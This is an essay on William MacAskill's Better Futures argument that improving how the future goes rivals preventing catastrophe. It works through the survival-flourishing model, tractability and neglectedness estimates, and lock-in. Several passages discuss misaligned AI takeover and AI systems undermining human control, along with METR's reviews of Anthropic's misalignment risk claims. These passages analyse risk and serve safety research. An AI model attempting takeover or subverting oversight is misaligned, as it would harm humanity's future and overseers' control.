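# The survival-first objection to MacAskill's Better Futures case for flourishing

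## The case for flourishing: the model and its numbers

Longtermism is the view that the best things people can do now are mostly those with the best effects on the very long-run future. Its defenders reason that the future may hold vastly more lives than the present, so a lasting change in how it goes would outweigh almost any near-term benefit. Most people who act on this view try to prevent existential catastrophes, which are events that would destroy nearly all of the future's value, such as an engineered pandemic or a takeover by misaligned AI. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for a second aim of roughly equal standing, which is to improve how well the future goes if civilisation survives. The survival-first objection is that survival is more tractable, that nothing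 else is possible without it, and that work on flourishing is too speculative to compete.

In two of the series' essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a surviving civilisation would probably fall far short of its potential. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set out the model in a supplement.

The Better Futures essays defend only rough parity between work on flourishing and work on survival, but the announcement of the series goes slightly further. The opening essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, puts work on flourishing "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival, and MacAskill writes there that doubts about tractability keep him from ranking flourishing higher. In the announcement, Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he writes that there is more at stake in flourishing, "so maybe that should be our main focus".

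### The SF model

MacAskill and Trammell derive their model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They measure the value of a future by how much better or worse the universe is for containing intelligent life that began on Earth. Total extinction of such life has value 0. A best feasible future, which has value 1, is one at the 99.99th percentile of one's probability distribution over how valuable the future will be. An even better future could have a value above 1.

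Values between 0 and 1 are defined by gambles. A future has value 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. So a step from 0.5 to 0.6 matters as much as a step from 0 to 0.1. A future could also be wonderful by any ordinary standard and still have a value of 0.01, if the best feasible futures are good enough.

The derivation starts by setting aside effects before 2100, which a longtermist takes to be a small part of the total. The rest splits according to whether civilisation survives the century:

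EV(future) = P(survive this century) × EV(future | survive this century) + P(not survive) × EV(future | not survive)

Non-survival, to begin with, means an event that locks in a future of zero value, so the second product vanishes. The first still runs two things together, because a civilisation could get past 2100 and perish in 2300. MacAskill and Trammell therefore split it again, by whether survival continues for a much longer stretch, say a billion years. If almost all value lies in the distant future, a civilisation that perishes in 2300 contributes next to nothing, which leaves:

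EV(future) ≈ P(survive this century) × P(survive later centuries | survive this one) × EV(future | survive both)

They then assume that nothing anyone does now can change the middle term. It becomes a constant, the same for every option, and dividing every option by the same constant leaves their ranking as it was. Two factors remain:

EV′(future) ≈ S × F

S, or Surviving, is the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe this century. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future. The model also assumes that F is positive; if F were negative, raising S would do harm.

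MacAskill and Trammell concede that the assumption about later centuries is not strictly true, but they think dropping it would strengthen their case. They expect measures against risk in later centuries to look more like work on flourishing than like work on this century's dangers. A world that has just averted one catastrophe is also probably prone to others, which makes saving it worth less. The assumption is still the step in the derivation most open to dispute, because anything that brought about lasting low risk would raise the term they hold fixed.

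### What counts as surviving

MacAskill and Trammell count an outcome as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and they define S as the probability that nothing happens this century to lock in a future that poor. They don't require a value of exactly zero because, on many moral views, even a takeover by misaligned AI would leave a future with some value, so nearly everything longtermists now do would count as work on F.

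Survival in this sense is different from the survival of the human species. If a superintelligence with worthless goals took permanent control but left people alive, civilisation would not have survived. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, civilisation would still have a significant chance of survival, according to Forethought's supplement, because MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one.

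A third notion is the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligence. In March 2025, a few months before the essays came out, the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's online forum) held a debate on whether extra work does more good by lowering the chance of "our" extinction or by raising the value of futures in which "we" survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life. In the accompanying discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill pointed out that under this definition an AI that killed everyone and then built its own civilisation would itself be Earth-originating intelligence, so its takeover would not count as extinction. On his reading, most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future.

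Tremlett, who organised the debate, replied that a world without humans but full of non-conscious AI systems was meant to be a central case of extinction. Whether a world of AIs without humans counted as extinction therefore depended on whether the AIs were conscious. MacAskill thought that if AI took over, there was at least an 80% chance that many of the AIs would be conscious. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thought that AI successors would probably not matter morally at all.

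The essays instead count preventing a valueless AI takeover as part of Surviving. Comparisons of MacAskill's remarks from March and August have to allow for this change, because in March he read the "better futures" side as including most of AI safety, and in August he did not. The survival risk is also larger in the essays. Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction of Earth-originating intelligence this century at much less than 1%, and MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return towards it at 1% to 5%. The essays' main example uses a 20% risk of non-survival, which has to cover AI takeover too.

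The authors admit that the new line between S and F handles some cases awkwardly. A takeover by AIs that went on to create something of modest value would lower F but not change S. Risks of astronomical suffering also come under F, although many people would class them as catastrophes.

### The 80%/10% example

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. MacAskill describes these figures as close to his own views (whether survival is that likely is a separate dispute). The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of a best feasible future.

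Removing all risk of non-survival would raise S to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Solving non-flourishing completely would raise F to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The second gain is 36 times the first. Nobody expects to solve either problem completely, but in this model each gain is proportional to the share of the problem removed, so removing 1% of each problem gives the same ratio.

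Comparing S and F point by point gives a smaller number. One extra percentage point of S adds 0.1 points of expected value and one extra point of F adds 0.8, so a point of F is worth 8 points of S. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would therefore do as much good as eliminating the risk of non-survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1.

The figure of 36 is higher than 8 because it compares a large step with a small one. One per cent of the non-flourishing problem is 0.9 points of F, whereas one per cent of the non-survival problem is only 0.2 points of S. MacAskill and Trammell prefer 36 because they assess separately how hard it is to solve a given proportion of a problem. Much of the comparison between flourishing and survival therefore still depends on that later assessment.

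In general, solving non-flourishing gains S(1 − F) and solving non-survival gains F(1 − S), so the ratio of the two is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

This is the odds of surviving, S/(1 − S), divided by the corresponding odds for F. It equals 1 when S and F are equal, and it grows quickly as S nears 100% and F nears zero. The table gives its value for the main example and for the three pairs of values that MacAskill and Trammell use to mark out the range they consider reasonable.

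| S | F | Gain from solving non-survival | Gain from solving non-flourishing | Ratio | Worth of one point of F, in points of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 | 99 |

A range from 1.9 to 9,801 says little until one knows where in it the truth lies, and that depends mostly on F.

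### Why the essays put Flourishing so low

The case for a low F begins with how few futures come close to the best possible one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider moral views on which value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. A civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies. On these views, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

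Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses of matter and energy probably yield far more value than almost all others, just as a few cities or fortunes are far larger than the rest. If so, a civilisation that spread further but chose a merely good use would miss most of the possible value, and its inhabitants might be content and never notice. It could go wrong by creating too few beings or the wrong kind, by treating digital minds as property, or by filling the galaxies with bliss when what mattered was friendship and achievement, or the reverse.

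They illustrate the effect of such errors with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the factors are multiplied, one bad factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The model shows how F could be low, but it is not evidence that F is low, because the number of factors is a free choice. With two factors, the average is 0.25.

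People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They doubt it, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, those facts may well strike most people as alien, and people may decline to follow them or even to learn them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same view. Even two convinced classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and a small error could lose most of the value.

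They see more hope in trade. If most people want a pleasant life around nearby stars and a minority cares about distant galaxies, each group can have nearly everything it wants. Such bargains work less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible for different ends. They also make extortion possible, in which one group threatens to create something another abhors.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. Some of the considerations in the essay raised his estimate to about 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These are considered judgements, and other people who accept much of the reasoning reach different estimates. At Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, expected a spacefaring civilisation to attain about 0.0001% of all possible value. MacAskill thought that anyone unsure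 which moral view or picture of the future is correct would find so low a figure hard to maintain.

### Common-sense Eutopia

That kind of uncertainty also favors the survival-first side. At the symposium, MacAskill described a future he called Common-sense Eutopia. In it, a very large population lives extremely well, and people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, science is complete and the Earth is a natural paradise. But this society never leaves the solar system, and it ends when the Sun dies in about five billion years.

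There are roughly 10²² stars within reach. If value is proportional to resources, Common-sense Eutopia achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. Since value is defined in terms of gambles, a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society across all the stars, with near-term extinction otherwise, would then be better than a certain Common-sense Eutopia. MacAskill said this "seems wild" and that he found it the most serious problem facing classical utilitarianism. His discomfort isn't limited to tiny probabilities, since he also thought it problematic to prefer a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a Common-sense Eutopia twenty times the size. On the proportional view, that gamble is worth twice as much as a certain Common-sense Eutopia of the original size.

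The obvious remedy is to suppose that value has an upper limit. MacAskill remarked that anyone who adopts a limit for this reason should set it very low by cosmic standards, so that Common-sense Eutopia already achieves more than half of the maximum value. F could then be high. With S at 80%, an F of 50% lowers the ratio from 36 to 4, and an F of 80% lowers it to 1. With an F of 90%, survival is the larger problem by more than two to one. The scale argument therefore needs both good odds of survival and a moral view on which pleasant, free and peaceful futures usually miss most of what matters.

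Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with an upper limit are just as demanding. Suppose that the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. Human affairs are a tiny part of that total, and over so small an interval the curve is practically a straight line, so the view behaves like the proportional one. Suppose instead that the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, with good and bad things totalled separately and each total subject to its own limit. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars that devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things would contain a whole star system's worth of them, enough to cancel more than half of the achievable value. (A small, clean future would do well on this view. Expansion is what brings in the ruinous trace of suffering.)

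The only relaxed views are those that limit the difference humanity makes, set the limit low, and subtract the bad from the good before applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible on other grounds. On such a view, a future in which galaxies full of joy exactly offset galaxies full of misery is no better than extinction, but adding one utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future.

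The intuition about Common-sense Eutopia is therefore hard to build into a tidy theory, but it may still be right, and MacAskill does not say it is wrong. He told the symposium that views with diminishing value are "also really problematic", that the subject is in "impossibility theorem territory", and that he is not excited about any positive view.

Someone in that position has to spread credence over several views, and the result depends on how those views are put on a common scale. Forethought's essays give an example with three equally credible views. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first, which is unbounded, and 0.8 on the other two. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on all three, the average is about 0.53, and a civilisation that could count on such a utopia would have a ratio of 3.5 at 80% survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this averaging method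 because it would reduce the influence of the unbounded view whenever astronomers found the universe to be larger. The methods they think more plausible give that view more weight, which lowers F again. They call such comparisons "very thorny" and don't draw strong conclusions from them.

### Three rough estimates

MacAskill and Trammell use a framework common in effective altruism to get from the size of the two problems to which one should take priority. Scale is the value of solving a given proportion of a problem. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in those resources would solve.

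Better Futures estimates that non-flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than non-survival, allowing for uncertainty about S and F. That is a generous reading of its own range. Someone who gave equal weight to its three pairs of values, on a single scale of value, would expect to gain about 74% of the best feasible value from solving non-flourishing and about 6% from solving non-survival, a ratio of roughly 12. The very large ratios contribute little to this average because they arise where almost nothing is at stake in survival. A figure near 100 requires confidence that F is low, or a reason to think that more is at stake on the moral views that make F low.

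Better Futures estimates that flourishing receives between a tenth and a hundredth of the quality-adjusted money and labour that survival does, and calls this "just a rough guesstimate". Most people want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but few think about how a distant civilisation should use other galaxies. Forethought's supplement estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, which would roughly cancel the advantage in neglectedness. It describes this tractability estimate as the least certain of the three numbers.

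## Is survival the more tractable goal?

The survival-first side expects extra effort to produce more progress on survival than on flourishing. In *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) argued on the EA Forum that the most likely threats to survival are well known, and that people have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. Fields such as biosecurity and AI safety offer clear points of leverage. He wrote that there is "no singular control knob" for the value of the long-run future.

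People disagree about how well the threats are understood. Manheim relied on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes of extinction. Another forum user, Nuño Sempere, pointed out that the review's abstract includes the phrase "deep uncertainty", because human extinction would take events that have been very rare or have never happened. Manheim replied that the abstract is describing human-made dangers, and that these are the critical ones. Knowing this would help people decide which dangers to focus on, but it wouldn't show how much any particular measure would lower the risk.

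Survival also has more potential allies. At Tremlett's symposium, a forum user called OscarD argued that a broader coalition would support preventing extinction than changing civilisation's long-run course. David Moss thought this might depend on how concrete the proposal was. "Longtermist trajectory change" is an unappealing slogan, but promoting democracy might attract more people than reducing risk from AI, though he added that his side's initial research did not suggest this. Some work on flourishing could also meet active opposition. Forethought's supplement gives the example of people who, out of self-interest, refuse to grant AI systems any welfare rights, even if granting them would be right in the long run.

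A single company, foundation or country can also reduce some risks to survival on its own. It can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers, or subsidise far-UVC lighting, which uses ultraviolet light to sterilise indoor air. It can also fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For flourishing, the obvious steps on AI rights, space governance and collective decision-making need regulation, often international, and so depend on persuading other people.

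MacAskill and Trammell make these last two points themselves, and they accept that work on flourishing is less tractable. They also worry that much of it will not produce benefits in time, which is a separate problem. The disagreement is over how much less tractable work on flourishing is.

For AI, the contrast between technical fixes and regulation is less sharp than it looks. Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. If he is right, one company's alignment research does little to reduce the risk from a less careful rival, and survival also requires rules that bind competitors. Some questions about flourishing are so obscure that hardly anyone has taken a side. MacAskill and Trammell think a sensible proposal for governing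 resources beyond the solar system might meet very little resistance for now. Tyler John argued at the symposium that few powerful people are competing for control of the distant future, so a change that shifts power only later avoids a fight with those who want power today.

### Latent demand

MacAskill supports his claim that people want survival much more than a better future by estimating what they would pay for it. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so it treats cutting one person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points as worth about $10,000. Cutting the risk by that much for all of the roughly 340 million Americans would be worth about $3.4 trillion, though MacAskill says only that the figure is over $1 trillion. He does not expect anyone to spend such sums, but he takes them as a sign of latent demand, which he expects society to mobilise as evidence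 of the danger grows. Hardly anyone has a comparable desire to ensure that, if a misaligned AI killed everyone, it would at least produce a somewhat better future afterwards.

OscarD had asked whether survival having many potential supporters would favour work on survival or on flourishing. It would make survival less neglected, which favours work on flourishing, but also easier to make progress on, which favours work on survival. MacAskill accepted the framing and answered that neglectedness matters more. By August, he and Trammell thought the two effects roughly cancelled out. They acknowledge in Forethought's supplement that telling people about a danger they would already pay to avoid may be much easier than getting them to care about something new.

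Which effect is stronger depends on what it takes to turn the demand into spending. If governments and the public will recognize the danger anyway, they will spend money on reducing it without prompting, and an extra donation now adds less. If they will recognize it only when somebody makes the case, then making the case is an unusually good use of money.

Two participants at the symposium doubted the trillion-dollar figure. Christopher Clay thought the value of a statistical life reflects a government's wish to avoid blame more than public sentiment, and noted that much more is spent per life on air transport than on preventing disease. Tremlett called the value of a statistical life a yardstick for choosing between a department's investments. He said the US government would spend far more than $10 million per person to free hostages, and probably far less on some cheap ways of saving lives.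 He did not think anyone could extrapolate the number to extinction, because officials designed it for small trade-offs.

These doubts weaken the dollar figure much more than the comparison. Even if the true demand were a hundredth of $3.4 trillion, $34 billion would still be far more than anyone would pay for the good governance of other galaxies. But the figure doesn't help us decide whether flourishing is 10 or 100 times more neglected. A smaller latent demand would also weaken both effects OscarD described.

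Events in September 2026 partially tested MacAskill's prediction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported a surge of public attention to AI risk after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears of human extinction. The chief executives of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. Casey Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put the views of Coxon's post at 159 million and remarked that the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk as fantasy. The surge fits MacAskill's expectation that interest would grow as signs of danger appeared. It also supports the survival-first reading, since one person's post set off much of it for almost no money, though the attention is still far from producing a trillion dollars or a binding law.

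### Reasons to expect a limited gap

MacAskill and Trammell give several general reasons for thinking that flourishing cannot be hopelessly less tractable than survival. For the first, they assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Their figures imply that each doubling solves about 10% of a typical problem, so ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would solve it completely. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1% of it, and the thousandfold increase solves only 10%. A single doubling would solve nearly all of a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and large, neglected problems that easy must be rare. Problems that seem at all tractable should therefore often lie within about two orders of magnitude of each other in tractability.

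Two orders of magnitude, however, is enough to allow for the whole 10- to 100-fold gap that MacAskill and Trammell estimate. If survival is a typical problem and flourishing is 100 times less tractable, a thousandfold increase in work on flourishing would solve 1% of it.

The argument also applies only to problems that seem at all tractable, and one of the critics' objections is that promoting flourishing does not. According to MacAskill and Trammell, a truly intractable problem usually either is impossible even in theory, like building a perpetual motion machine, or has no visible plan of attack, like time travel. They think the areas they recommend fit neither description. Manheim doubts that there is a plan, because he thinks the system is too complex to steer.

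The next reason in Better Futures is that nobody can be very sure how hard it is to make progress in a barely explored area. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that work on flourishing is as tractable as work on survival, and otherwise expects it to achieve nothing. Its expected tractability is then a tenth of survival's, which is the favourable end of the range in Better Futures. With a 1% chance, it is a hundredth. On this simple picture, anyone who believes survival is more than 100 times as tractable has to be over 99% sure that work on flourishing will fail, which is hard to justify when so few people have tried it. The calculation assumes that failed work does no harm. If it might do harm, its expected value is lower still and could be negative.

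Work on flourishing also covers many separate areas, and MacAskill and Trammell think it unlikely that all of them are hopeless. If ten areas each had an independent 10% chance of being tractable, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. If the areas were either all tractable or all intractable, that chance would be 10%. The real figure is presumably in between, because several of the areas face the same obstacle, the need for regulation.

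A single success could still be worth a great deal. In the toy model of five multiplied factors, perfecting one factor would double F from about 3% to about 6%. With S at 80%, that would do four times as much good as removing all risk of non-survival, though perfecting a whole factor would be very hard.

### The AI safety track record

At the symposium, MacAskill said that the precedent of AI safety and biosecurity moved him most. A decade ago, risks from AI takeover and engineered pathogens seemed very intractable. There was almost nowhere to work or donate outside two small research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and both he and Trammell were sceptical. Since then, researchers have worked out which projects are most promising, helped by advances in machine learning, and founders have built organisations that can put money and talent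 to use. There are now dozens of organisations that MacAskill and Trammell consider great, and they expect similar effort to bring similar progress on flourishing.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected, asking, "Do you really think we are functionally 'safer' right now?" Tractability depends on the share of the problem solved, and a field can grow from two institutes to dozens while the danger it works on grows faster.

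METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

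METR had much fuller access for a second assessment, which covered the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The limited capability of AI systems protects us only temporarily, because AI companies are working hard to remove the limits. The precedent MacAskill and Trammell rely on is therefore weaker than it sounds. It shows that effort can build a field around a problem that once looked hopeless, but it doesn't yet show that the field has solved much of the problem.

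The reviews also raise problems for the survival-first side. Manheim named AI safety as one of the areas with clear points of leverage, yet after a decade of growth in the field, METR's reassurance about catastrophic misalignment still rested mainly on what the models could not do. If survival is harder to secure than its advocates suppose, the gap in tractability between survival and flourishing is smaller. But bad news about AI safety also lowers S, which makes survival a bigger problem. With F at 10%, a fall in S from 80% to 50% cuts the scale ratio from 36 to 9, reducing flourishing's advantage in scale.

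Nobody can yet say which effect is larger. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, described the science of loss-of-control risk as being at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, nobody can tell what share of the problem a decade of work has solved. METR's reviews also cover only one company's models at one moment, and they do not cover progress in biosecurity.

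### How large a gap would favour survival?

MacAskill and Trammell put a number on each part of their framework but do not multiply the numbers together. With a factor of 100 for scale, 10 to 100 for neglectedness, and 10 to 100 against flourishing for tractability, the product has a low end and a high end:

100 × 10 ÷ 100 = 10

100 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,000

On these figures, an extra unit of resources would do 10 to 1,000 times as much good if it went to flourishing rather than survival, far more than the rough parity they claim. Such caution may be wise when all three inputs are guesses, but their claim then includes a large unstated discount. The two extremes are also less likely than they look, because latent demand for survival widens the gaps in both neglectedness and tractability, which pulls the product back towards 100.

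By the same method, work on survival does more good if its advantage in tractability is larger than the scale ratio multiplied by the neglectedness ratio. The table gives this threshold for several scale ratios.

| Scale ratio | Basis | Break-even gap if flourishing is 10 times more neglected | Break-even gap if it is 100 times more neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | S = 65%, F = 50% | 19 | 190 |
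| 4 | S = 80%, F = 50% | 40 | 400 |
| 12 | Equal weight on the authors' three pairs of values | 120 | 1,200 |
| 36 | S = 80%, F = 10% | 360 | 3,600 |
| 100 | The authors' overall estimate | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With a scale ratio of 1.9 and a neglectedness ratio of 10, survival is the better goal if it is more than 19 times as tractable as flourishing, which is well within MacAskill and Trammell's range of 10 to 100. In the main example, it would have to be more than 360 times as tractable. The tractability objection is therefore strongest when F is fairly high. Someone who accepts an F of 10% has to argue either that the tractability gap is several times wider than MacAskill and Trammell allow, or that flourishing is less neglected than they think.

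The second option is plausible. Many people work to protect democracy, for instance, and anyone who counts their efforts as work on flourishing will put the neglectedness ratio well below 10. MacAskill and Trammell would reply that a popular area can still contain neglected problems. Many people worry about autocracy, but very few work on preventing AI-assisted military coups.

All the figures in the table are calculated from Forethought's numbers or the SF model, and they are only as accurate as the guesses that go into them.

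### Overlapping interventions

All of this assumes that work on survival and work on flourishing are different activities, which Maxime Riché doubted in a reply to Manheim's post. His examples of the best ways to reduce extinction risk were better control of AI systems and less misuse of them, and his examples of the best ways to improve the long-run future were technical alignment and better AI governance. He thought that these overlap so much that neither pair is clearly harder than the other. He concluded that people who say the two goals call for the same interventions and people who say the goals differ vastly in tractability cannot both be right.

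Manheim replied that Riché had introduced a distinction that was not in the post. He said most people would call both of Riché's lists efforts to reduce extinction risk, so comparing them has no bearing on whether survival is more tractable than flourishing. If Riché was right, Manheim added, the problem was the framing of the whole debate week. He suggested trying the same analysis on the other kinds of change that commenters had proposed for improving the future. When Tyler John argued that people could steer the future by building powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, Manheim similarly replied that this was an argument for investing in AI alignment, which most people would place closer to preventing existential risk.

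MacAskill read the March definitions as counting most alignment work as improving the future, and on that reading Riché had a point. Under the essays' definitions, however, most items on both of Riché's lists belong under Surviving. His claim that the same intervention cannot differ in tractability is also hasty, because a single project can solve 1% of one problem and 0.01% of another.

Some projects would improve both survival and flourishing, and for these it matters little which goal is more tractable. In the main example, a point of F is worth 8 points of S, so an alignment project that raised S by one point and F by only an eighth of a point would get half of its value from each. Decisions about what goals to give AI systems would probably affect both. MacAskill and Trammell want to find goals that would lead to a good future even if alignment failed and the AI took over. Manheim's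 objection is strongest against work that does almost nothing for survival, such as deciding who should own other star systems.

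## Is work on flourishing too speculative?

Critics who call work on flourishing speculative mean that nobody can know whether its effects will last, or whether they will be good. Such work could be quite achievable and still be a poor bet. For example, a government might easily pass a law on the rights of AI systems with no idea whether the law would still matter in a thousand years, or whether it would do more good than harm.

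Manheim made this case in his March 2025 post. He argued that the threats to survival are well known, but that improving the future beyond survival involves an open-ended set of possibilities that nobody has explored well. He saw very little evidence about what works to guide the future, and no strong precedent for guiding a complex civilisation over thousands of years. He also thought it plausible that most interventions would help in many futures and do harm in many others, and that we are unlikely to learn how probable each future is. He made an exception for avoiding extinction.

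Nick Laing, who largely agreed with him, listed reforms that people had pursued to make the future better, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, the ban on poison gas and free HIV treatment. In most cases, campaigners fought for a concrete change in the law or customs of their time. Laing wanted more work of that kind but struggled to see how less immediate work would succeed. The reforms show that people can improve the future on purpose, but the oldest date back only a couple of centuries.

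Doubts like Manheim's reduce an intervention's expected value, but not always to zero. Suppose a reform, if it lasts, has a 60% chance of raising F by one percentage point and a 40% chance of lowering it by one point, for an expected gain of 0.2 points. If the reform has only a 10% chance of lasting, the expected gain falls to 0.02 points, a fiftieth of the one-point gain its supporters hope for. In the main example, that would still be as valuable as raising S by 0.16 points. But if the reform is equally likely to raise or lower F by one point, its expected effect is zero however long it lasts.

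In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell already give unpredictable consequences as one reason they think flourishing is less tractable. A critic who accepts their 10- to 100-fold discount and then adds another for speculativeness may be counting some of the same doubt twice.

### Washing out and lock-in

At Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is forever, whereas the effects of changes to values and institutions may fade until they make no predictable difference to the far future. He thought the main exception would be a lock-in event, after which some feature of civilisation stays fixed for a very long time. He asked MacAskill whether the case for flourishing depended on such an event being likely soon. Mogensen acknowledged that the case for survival also depends on an assumption, because surviving this century has a lasting effect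 only if the danger later subsides.

MacAskill gives his full reply in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that civilisation has always been in flux, but he doesn't think this tells us much about the future, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control of events because they die, cannot choose their successors' values, and face rivals, inventions and disasters that upset their plans. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, could remove most of these limits.

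MacAskill's first route to lock-in draws on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In this scenario, one power dominates the world after AGI is developed and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. It puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution. The power keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

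The second route is through space. A star system is "defence-dominant" if it is much easier to hold than to conquer. If most star systems are like this, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely, and the initial distribution will shape everything that follows, even if some owners later trade. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI transforms industry. He estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

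Most decisions today would not lock anything in by themselves. MacAskill told Mogensen that they matter mainly through a "billiards dynamic", in which a choice made now affects a later lock-in. Current ideas about AI rights, for example, might influence a law that AGI later enforces forever. Power can also build on itself. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. In that case, the decisive moment could come before anyone had the means to make a regime permanent.

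Manheim's objection applies most strongly to these indirect effects. A norm about AI rights would have to survive until the permanent decision, influence that decision, and push it in the intended direction, and the uncertainty compounds with each step.

MacAskill expects events this century to determine about a third of the variance in the future's value, and he attributes most of that third to things other than human extinction or AI takeover. At the symposium, he said that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said that the answer depended a lot on what lock-in meant and that he hadn't thought about it much.

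That disagreement matters less than it seems to. The symposium's narrow definition of extinction left out takeovers by conscious AIs, so his claim doesn't imply that lock-in under human control is more likely than a failure to survive in the broader sense the essays use. And the case for flourishing needs lock-in to be only likely enough that a chance to influence it is worth having.

The economist Robin Hanson raised another doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier book. He argued that even if one power dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time, its values would not last forever, because it would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. But MacAskill and Trammell suggest the same period for long-term survival in the SF model, and an effect that lasted that long would hardly count as having washed out.

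### Which interventions are robustly good?

The better lock-in works, the more damage a mistake can do. Manheim warned that Tyler John's plan for powerful AI agents could backfire this way because, without much more progress in alignment, agents with simple goals would guarantee a terrible outcome, almost certainly including human extinction. Some events might also settle the future without anyone being able to tell in which direction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response to the essays, suggests that preventing such events could be important for anyone who expects the future to be good.

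In the comments on Forethought's announcement of the series, Ben West argued that it is hard to find interventions that are robustly likely to create flourishing, and that preventing human extinction is often one of the most robust interventions. He gave the example of granting rights to digital beings, which might protect them from harm but could also make humans lose power immediately, because digital beings could greatly outnumber them.

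MacAskill discusses the same difficulty in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). If digital beings could vote, they would soon cast almost all the votes. If humans owned them, as people now own software, most of the beings who will ever live might be property. He says he has no good answer. Even the effect on survival is unclear, because AIs with rights would have less reason to attempt a takeover, but granting too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control.

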